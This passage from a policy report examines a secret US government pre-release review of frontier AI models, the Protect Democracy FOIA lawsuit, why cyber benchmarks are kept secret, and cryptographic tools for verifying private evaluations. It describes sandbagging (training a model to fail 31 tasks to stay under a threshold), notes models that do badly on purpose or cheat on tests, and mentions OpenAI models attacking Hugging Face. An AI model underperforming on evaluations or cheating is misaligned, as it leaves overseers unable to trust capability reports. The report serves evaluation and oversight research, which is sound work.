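Outsiders can't tell which ability or event led to the directive, or what changed in those 18 days. Anthropic may have added safeguards, further tests may have shown the models were less dangerous than officials feared, or the reason may have had little to do with either model's abilities. Each explanation would call for a different response. If safeguards solved the problem, other developers should copy them, but if the first tests were wrong, the government should improve its tests. Without published criteria,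 outsiders can't learn from the episode or check whether the government would treat another company's model the same way.

Officials based the directive on export-control powers, not on the classified benchmark, which wasn't due until 1 August. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never used those powers to control access to an AI model. The directive also shows that the order's ban on licensing gives developers little protection. The ban limits only what section 3 authorises, so the government can still use its other powers, and under section 5 the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

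Developers know all this when they decide whether to join the "voluntary" framework. In late June, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its newest models to government-vetted partners, even though no public order required it. The Mondaq article suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice. This is plausible, although the article also notes that officials had cut a planned 90-day review to 30 days, so the industry had some influence over the terms.

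### A framework that only companies have seen

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, an unnamed White House official confirmed this to reporters but would not describe the framework's contents. The official said that its being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details and that the order does not require the government to publish the framework.

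Some of the contents have leaked. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) summarises what people briefed on the meetings told Axios:

- A covered model is a closed one, meaning that outsiders can't download it, with advanced capabilities that could put national security at risk. The framework apparently doesn't define either part of this clearly.
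- Open models are excluded, and the framework does not restrict them after release.
- During the 30-day review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees have only restricted access to it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the final text may differ. If the summary is right, the definition is surprisingly loose, because almost any leading model has advanced capabilities that could put national security at risk. Coverage would then depend almost entirely on the classified threshold, and a company that read the framework still wouldn't know whether its model was covered until the NSA had tested it.

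Excluding open models leaves a large gap in the framework. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so a head start for defenders would be most valuable for these models. If UK AISI's July estimate of how far open models lag is right, an open model could reach today's threshold in less than a year, and the framework would not cover it. The government may have excluded open models because many come from Chinese developers, who are unlikely to give them to the NSA, but that doesn't explain why it excluded American ones.

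### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) has six parts. The first three cover the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal authority. The other three cover the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that the order also created.

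Protect Democracy asked for what it calls the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmark or its threshold. It also asked the agencies to respond quickly, partly because Congress had to decide whether to extend a law, due to expire on 30 September, that protects companies when they share information with GOLD EAGLE.

The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. When Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, none of the four agencies had produced any records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to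 AI companies, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

The government answered on 30 October, twelve weeks after the request. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that accompanied the refusal. Such an index lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, so that a court can judge the reasons.

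| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The numbers refer to exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

- Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. According to the government's letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
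- Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps confidential. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law that was due to expire in September. It encourages companies to report cyber threats by protecting what they share.
- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. The government says it derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted.
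- Exemption 5 protects some internal documents, such as advice to the president, discussions before a decision and the advice of government lawyers.

The fourth exemption seems the strongest. An AI company's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and the company may have shared it only because it expected confidentiality. But this argument applies much less to the criteria for choosing the partners than to their names.

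The reasons for withholding the framework are harder to assess. Exemption 1 covers only classified information, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework wasn't classified. The government may have classified the text later, the official may have been careless, or the companies may have seen an unclassified version that left out sensitive parts. Agencies can normally use exemption 5 to withhold discussions about a rule, but not a rule they have adopted and are applying. The framework was finished, and officials had explained it to outside companies. The exemption for presidential communications is somewhat broader, so the government could still win on that ground.

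Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and the government says this record has no such part. That is hard to believe, since the framework is seven pages long and Trump had already published its outline in his order. The framework presumably repeats the order's 30-day period and the role of trusted partners, which can't be secret.

The first message about trusted partners in the index is dated 25 June, more than five weeks before the agencies finished the framework, so officials were selecting partners before they had settled the written rules. The government's only record on legal authority is a draft executive order dated nine days before Trump signed the final one, so officials may have written no separate legal analysis. A purely voluntary programme may hardly need one, but the June directive was not voluntary and clearly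 did.

In the documents it had reviewed by early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. Even if a judge orders the release, the records will come too late for the September deadline for which Protect Democracy wanted them.

### Why a government would keep a cyber test secret

According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. The full case for secrecy is stronger than this argument and goes well beyond the usual concern about contamination.

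A realistic hacking benchmark contains vulnerable systems, instructions and software that checks whether an attack has worked. A developer can use these to train a model by letting it attempt thousands of attacks and rewarding the ones that succeed. If the NSA published its benchmark, hostile governments could use it to train their own models to hack. Some items may also involve flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which attackers could exploit even without an AI model.

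Publication would also show adversaries what the American government can and can't detect. If they learned that the benchmark covers attacks on office networks thoroughly but barely covers attacks on power stations, they would know where a dangerous model was most likely to escape notice. Published scores could also reveal weaknesses in the testing. If the NSA published a low score for a foreign model, the developer might realise that the agency had failed to draw out the model's best performance.

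Developers could also train their models to stay under the threshold. For example, on a benchmark with 200 tasks and a threshold of 50%, a model that solves 130 tasks scores 65% and is covered. A developer that knows the tasks can train the model to fail 31 of them, lowering its score to 49.5%. The model can still attack systems outside the test just as well, but the government treats it as safe. This is worse than ordinary contamination, which raises scores and would make the government too careful.

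Too much secrecy is also easier to correct than too much disclosure, because a government can publish a benchmark later but can't take it back once a rival has copied it.

These are good reasons to hide the test items, the methods of attack and some of the results, but they don't apply equally to everyone. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers, who have the most to gain from staying under the threshold. A company that submits several versions of a model and learns each time whether it is covered can gradually work out where the threshold is, even if it never sees a task. Withholding information from the public doesn't prevent this. And as long as the framework is voluntary, a company that wants to avoid a review can decline to take part, which is much easier than training a model to fail.

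A Semafor columnist took a more relaxed view in August, arguing that the government isn't hiding the ball because "there isn’t a ball to hide yet". He argues that nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe, that companies know more about the subject than the government does, and that the reviews mainly give officials early notice of what is coming. He compares the situation to aviation in the 1920s, when people had learned to fly but needed decades to make it safe. He thinks knowledge about offensive cyber capabilities is worth keeping private in any case.

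The framework's length gives this view some support, since seven pages leave little room for a sophisticated method. But the request didn't cover the benchmark itself, which could be far more elaborate. If there is little to hide, the case for hiding the framework is also weak, and the public has good reason to want to know that the government's review is mostly an early look. The comparison with aviation also supports disclosure, because flying became safer partly through public accident reports that every airline and manufacturer could learn from.

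### What outsiders can't do without the framework

Protect Democracy argues that the usual ways of holding a government to account don't work when its rules are unpublished. Congress and the courts are both forums in Bovens's sense, but Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and courts can't review decisions they can't identify.

AI safety researchers have a more practical complaint, which is that they cannot tell what the government's review covers. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and independent investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that companies and evaluators could then start working on the weaknesses described, but could not tell whether the government's review tested for this kind of failure. They might repeat work the NSA had already done, or wrongly assume the NSA had done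 it.

Secrecy also affects competition. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that publication would help the United States keep its lead over China and maintain public trust. The Next Web's report on the letter stresses that secrecy favours the largest companies. Those at the August meetings could start building the secure environment a review requires, while a smaller company whose model is approaching the threshold doesn't know what to prepare.

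The agencies' customers have a similar problem. A hospital that doesn't know the criteria for trusted partners can't apply, and can't object if the government chooses a competitor. In its request, Protect Democracy also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump closely follows how much companies donate to his political causes, but it presents no evidence that donations influenced the choice of partners. Secrecy makes such a suspicion impossible to prove or disprove, so honest officials would benefit from publishing the criteria.

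It also matters who runs the tests. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that AI can greatly improve people's lives or do the opposite, and that she hopes nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will be able to carry out the policy in the public's interest (Spanish version published by N+ as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*). She was speaking about CAISI, which has stopped publishing its research, but her point applies more strongly to the NSA, because a civilian agency's staff can at least present their methods at conferences and have other scientists criticise them.

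### Which parts could help an attacker

The table sorts the kinds of information in the benchmark and the framework by whether publishing them could help someone attack a computer system or hide a model's abilities. It combines what the order requires with what journalists have reported, and the actual documents may contain more.

| Information | Could it help an attacker? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
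| Test items and scoring software | Yes | A developer could train a model on them |
| List of attack methods the test covers | Yes | It shows which methods the government overlooks |
| Specific weaknesses found in a model or its safeguards | Yes, until fixed | Attackers could use them at once |
| Technical details of the secure environment | Yes | They could help someone steal an unreleased model |
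| Names of trusted partners | Somewhat | A thief would know who has early access |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Hardly | They describe who qualifies, not how anyone protects a system |
| Threshold described in words | Hardly | It doesn't reveal the tasks |
| Names of covered models | Hardly | Developers already advertise their models' abilities |
| Length of the review, and who decides | No | The order already gives most of this |
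| Legal authority, and how a developer can object | No | Neither concerns the test |

The hardest decision is whether to publish the names of the trusted partners. An unreleased model is an attractive target for thieves, and a community bank with access to one is probably easier to break into than the NSA. The government could avoid this risk by publishing only the number of partners in each sector, such as eleven banks and six electricity companies. Readers could then see whether any hospitals had access without learning which ones.

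Most of the first four rows belong to the benchmark, and most of the last five to the framework. Protect Democracy made roughly this distinction in its request, but the government treated both the same way in its refusal.

### A public threshold with classified tests

A possible compromise is to publish the threshold and keep the tests classified. Supporters can point to export controls, which the Commerce Department bases partly on secret intelligence about what other countries could do with American technology. The department still publishes a list of the products that need a licence, with exact technical limits.

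In October 2022, for example, the US government restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China. A chip was covered if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 was covered because it met the data threshold and could perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Anyone with a data sheet could do this calculation. Companies could tell whether a chip was restricted, and a member of Congress who thought the limit too lenient could argue for a lower one.

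The comparison supports the general idea that a government can publish a rule while keeping its reasons secret, but it fails in several respects.

A chip's speed is a stable physical quantity, while a model's score depends heavily on how the testers set up and mark the test. A published rule covering models that score above 50% on a classified test would be exact but useless, because nobody outside the government could work out the score. A model's abilities can also grow after release if someone builds a better harness, whereas a chip made below the speed limit normally stays below it.

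Staying under a public threshold also has different consequences for chips and AI models. Within weeks of the 2022 rule, Nvidia introduced the A800, a version of the A100 with a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second. The Commerce Department considered this a loophole and removed the data-rate limit from its rule a year later. The episode shows that companies design products around public thresholds. But the A800 was slower at exchanging data, while a model trained to do badly on a test may still be as capable as before.

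Not all export controls appear on the published list. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022, before publishing the general rule. The June directive to Anthropic likewise applied to one company and was not based on a published threshold. If officials kept that power for AI models, developers could use a public threshold to judge when a review was likely, but they could not be sure that a model below it would escape restriction.

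A description in words, like OpenAI's Critical threshold, would work better than a number. The NSA could state that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, within a stated budget and number of attempts. The agency would use its classified tests to decide whether a model meets the description. Publishing the description would not teach anyone to hack, and developers could not easily train their models to fail on tasks they had never seen.

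Outsiders could compare the NSA's decision with other evidence, even though they could not verify it. If a model completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack, in nine out of ten attempts and the NSA did not designate it, a journalist or senator could ask why. The NSA might have a good answer, since the simulated network has no human defenders. At present they can't ask, because they don't know what the threshold is supposed to mean or which models have reached it.

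### What a court or Congress could change

A judge in the Protect Democracy case can read the withheld records in private. This would let an independent person see the framework without making it public, and could settle whether the Freedom of Information Act allows the government to withhold all seven pages. But the case doesn't cover whether the threshold is too high or whether the NSA applied it fairly to Anthropic and OpenAI.

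Congress has more power to look into such matters. In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for an unclassified explanation of the current policy, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that a rigorous process for evaluating frontier models needs a basis in law and offered to help develop a "public, durable, and technically grounded" framework. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from the same week in which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked for clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates from the White House".

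The senators' format is a good model for a law. Such a law would require the agencies to publish the rules and put only the dangerous details in an annex for people with security clearance. Members of the intelligence committees could read the annex, question the Director of the NSA and compare the benchmark with the public description of the threshold. They could also hire technical experts with clearance, since few members could judge the quality of a hacking test themselves.

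Even with Democratic majorities in both houses, Trump could veto a bill requiring him to publish the framework, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Committees can investigate without his signature, and they could begin with the directive to Anthropic. The government has already withdrawn it, so explaining it would no longer interfere with a pending decision.

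## Checking a secret test without revealing it

If a judge or a senator examined the American government's secret framework and benchmark, everyone else would have to take their word for what they found. Cryptography can replace part of this trust. An evaluator can use commitments, protected hardware or zero-knowledge proofs to prove that it hasn't altered a secret test, or that a particular model got a particular score, without revealing the questions. Commitments take almost no computing and are ready to use. Protected hardware has worked in trials with small models, and zero-knowledge proofs take far more computing.

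### Fingerprints of the test items

A commitment fixes a secret without revealing it. *Design and Analysis of Secure Exam Protocols* (2015) describes a use in ordinary exams. The examiner publishes a commitment to a mark before the candidate reveals who she is, so the candidate can later check that she received the mark the examiner first chose.

An evaluator of AI models can let a reviewer check that a secret test hasn't changed by using a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files that give the same string. The evaluator publishes the string before the test and later shows the file to a reviewer, who computes the string again and compares it with the published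 one.

Hashing alone does not protect a short secret. If a developer committed to a threshold by hashing only the characters "60%", anyone could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number, called a salt, to the threshold before hashing, and later reveals both.

A fingerprint would have let CAISI prove that it had chosen its benchmarks before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, without naming a private one in advance. A developer could likewise prove that it had not raised a threshold after seeing the score, and the NSA could do the same with its classified threshold. But a fingerprint can only show that a text hasn't changed, and people may still disagree about what the text means. OpenAI's safety framework was already public when the company and the Midas Project disagreed about which models needed its safeguards, so a fingerprint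 would not have settled their dispute. A fingerprint is also useless unless someone outside the organization eventually sees the original text and can check that it matches.

*Hashmarks* (2023) applies the idea to tests of dangerous knowledge. Experts write questions and share them with hashed answers. A developer can hash its model's answer and check whether it matches, but a failed match doesn't reveal the correct answer. The hash function is deliberately slow, so trying millions of guesses takes a long time. The answer has to match exactly, so the method suits a name or a number but not an explanation of why an experiment failed.

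### Opening a random sample

A commitment shows that the items haven't changed, but not that they are good. To demonstrate their quality, the evaluator can reveal a random sample to a reviewer, but if it draws the sample itself, it can pick its best items. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff propose a way to draw the sample without giving the evaluator control over the selection.

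1. The evaluator hashes every item separately, each with its own salt, and signs the list of fingerprints.
2. It sends the list to several independent servers, which record when it arrived.
3. A network of computers called a randomness beacon publishes a new random number every three seconds. Nobody can predict or choose the number. The protocol uses one that does not yet exist when the servers register the list.
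4. That number and the list together determine which items the evaluator must open. Anyone can repeat the calculation.
5. The evaluator reveals those items and their salts, and the reviewer checks them against the list. An item that the evaluator fails to open counts as a failure.

Suppose that an evaluator commits to 200 items, 40 of them flawed, and the beacon selects 20. The chance that the first item is sound is 160/200. If it is, the chance for the second is 159/199, and so on down to 141/181 for the twentieth. The chance that the sample contains no flawed item is therefore

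(160/200) × (159/199) × … × (141/181) ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9%. On average the reviewer would find four flawed items.

The method is much less likely to catch a small number of flawed items. The sample misses all of them 34% of the time if ten of the 200 items are flawed, and 81% of the time if two are. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 27 of the 200 items are flawed. That would rule out errors on the scale of the original FrontierMath, but a benchmark with a 10% error rate could still pass.

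A dishonest evaluator could also register the same items many times in different orders, each producing a different sample, and show only the best result. In the example, 100 secret attempts raise the chance of getting at least one clean sample from 0.9% to about 59%. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the parties agree in advance on a name for the audit and on the servers they require. An honest server accepts only one list under each name, so the method works if at least one of the required servers is honest.

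The system needs little computation, and committing to 100,000 items took a fifth of a second on a laptop. But Karamuk and colleagues have tried it only with servers on a local testbed, and even if it works well, some things must still be taken on trust. It depends on the reviewer recognising flaws, and in SWE-bench Verified three engineers checked each item and still missed dozens of them. An evaluator that publishes the sample also has to replace a tenth of the test.

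The largest gap is that the evaluator might commit to one set of items and test the model on another. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, would require the owner to prove that the two sets are the same. It notes that this is easier if the test runs inside protected hardware, which can itself check the items against the commitment.

### Sealing the test inside a chip

Testing a private model on private questions normally exposes one or the other. Either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's computers, or the developer hands over the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that someone would need to copy the model. Few developers will share their weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that stolen weights also raise fears of misuse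 and threats to national security.

Both sides could give their material to a host they trust. This arrangement is simple, but it works only if the host deserves that trust. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST began offering something like this in July 2026. Developers can submit models, which NIST runs on datasets that the developers don't see.

With protected hardware, a chip takes over the host's role. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't read it or change the program running there. The chip also holds a secret key that nobody can extract. It uses the key to sign a statement of exactly which software it has loaded, a step called remote attestation.

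Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), at the University of Cambridge, designed a complete audit around such enclaves in *Attestable Audits*.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test items and on the code that runs and scores them.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a fingerprint of the image together with the key, and the developer and the auditor check the signature.
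3. The developer encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts its code and items, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. The enclave issues a signed statement that links the fingerprints of the model, the code and the items to that result. The statement goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which checks that its fingerprint matches the audited one and signs each answer.

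Without the last step, a developer could have a harmless model audited and sell a different one. That step requires the developer to serve customers from enclaves too, which is a much bigger commitment than a single audit.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and tested a compressed version of Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summarising and toxic language. They also ran the tests outside the enclave, with the compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

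| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on exam questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and it was about 110 times slower. The abstract's cost figures are easy to misread. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor, which in turn cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU. At the enclave's speed of 1.84 tokens per second, the 100 million tokens that UK AISI allows for one attempt at The Last Ones would take more than a year and a half.

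The prototype also scored 7.5 points lower than the full model, partly because of the compression. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an error like this would make the full model look safer than it is. The protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally dangerous.

Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which should remove most of the overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall to perhaps five times. But the design still requires everyone to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon for the prototype, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. An auditor can run the same test on several makers' chips and let readers decide which signature to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one of the chips could expose both the model and the test.

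### What the trials with real developers ran

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran a small trial of GPU enclaves with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old and openly available OpenAI model, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's confidential questions.

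A researcher wrote the test code using mock data, both organisations approved it, and the enclave ran it. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Trask and colleagues say the trial was about whether two organisations could agree on what to run. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined later acknowledged that it had missed the central milestone, because neither side had put a real secret at risk.

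*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes evaluations that Google DeepMind and its partners ran in the summer of 2026. The evaluators could not see the weights of Google's model, and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

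Each side also had code it didn't want to show the other. The software therefore lets a developer black out parts of its code, and it checks that the hidden parts can call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. This lets an evaluator approve the hidden code without reading it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the pilot fell short of this design in several ways.

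- Some of Google's code escaped both inspection and the automatic check. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source to confirm that it is the published version.
- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation, so an evaluator still has to trust Google to some extent.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026), the project's joint technical report, concludes that the method gives "cryptographic guarantees" of confidentiality. That claim is too strong for a pilot in which the company under test helped verify the seal. The pilot was still an advance on 2024, because both sides used material they wanted to protect.

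The model was the cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family and small enough to run on one GPU, though Google calls it "frontier class". NVIDIA, which makes the chips, measured that they slow a test by less than 5%, and MINT Research reports that the main costs were legal agreements and code review. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method works but not whether the model is safe. NIST is also working with OpenMined on similar evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

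### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For an AI evaluation, the statement might be that a model with a given fingerprint answers 83 of 100 specified questions correctly. A reader can check the proof without seeing the model's weights or trusting a chip.

A model's answer can be checked without revealing the model's weights because the answer is the result of a very long series of additions and multiplications. In a common kind of proof, software turns each of these steps into an equation and combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the check compares them at a point chosen at random from about 10^76 possibilities, a false calculation has practically no chance of passing. Random values mixed into the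 proof keep the weights hidden. A zkSNARK is a short proof of this type that a reader can check without questioning the person who made it.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that models with private weights reached stated levels of performance or fairness on public inputs. The paper describes this as the first demonstration across a sample of real-world models. If the questions are also private, the evaluator must first commit to them and then prove that it used the committed set, as *TRUCE* proposes.

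The proofs are in principle better evidence than enclaves, because they rely on mathematics rather than on a manufacturer. But proofs of this kind are orders of magnitude slower, which is partly why Schnabl and colleagues chose hardware. The trials with Anthropic and Google also used hardware. A proof also covers only the model with the stated fingerprint, so customers would need further evidence that the developer is selling them that model.

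### A verified score on a poor test

These methods can show that an evaluator ran a test as stated, but not that the test was worth running. Suppose a developer commits to 200 multiple-choice questions about biology and a threshold of 80%. The model gets one attempt per question and no tools, and it scores 70%. An enclave signs the result, and everything in the signed statement is true. But the questions may have little to do with making a weapon, the model might have scored 85% with a search engine, and 80% may be far too high a threshold. The signature would make this evaluation look more trustworthy than it is.

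Researchers have doubts even about careful tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings of the test. Reuel says evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. A model may also do badly on purpose, and an enclave would still sign that score.

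Another weakness of Schnabl and colleagues' design is that it reports only one overall result. If METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, the public might have received one signed time horizon instead of three, with no indication of how often the model had cheated. The auditor could avoid this by writing code that reports the score under each scoring rule.

A published design, which leaves the test items private, would expose many of the faults that cryptography can't, as the table shows.

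| Possible fault | Could these methods expose it? | Could a published design expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator changed the items or threshold after seeing the score | Yes, with a commitment | Only the threshold, if published beforehand |
| The developer sells a different model from the one tested | Yes, if customers also use enclaves | No |
| Many official answers are wrong | Yes, if a competent reviewer opens a random sample | No |
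| The test measures the wrong risk | No | Yes, in most cases |
| Elicitation was weak | No | Yes, if it covers the harness, attempts and token limits |
| The threshold is too lenient | No | Yes, if it gives the threshold and the reasons for it |
| The model behaves differently outside the test | No | Only in part |

However, a published design can be inaccurate, and the two approaches together can reveal the error. If a model report lists ten attempts per question but the code allows only one, readers of the report won't notice. An enclave's signature includes the fingerprint of the code that ran, so a regulator that has read the code can check whether that code matches the published description.

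An evaluator with limited time should publish the design first, because outsiders learn very little from a proof that it followed a procedure they don't know. It should also routinely add a commitment, which takes seconds. An enclave is worth the legal work mainly when the questions are too sensitive to send to the developer, as with private tests of biological or hacking ability. The trials so far used written prompts, so an evaluator would have to fit a simulated company network inside the enclave, or securely connect one to it, before running something like The Last Ones there.
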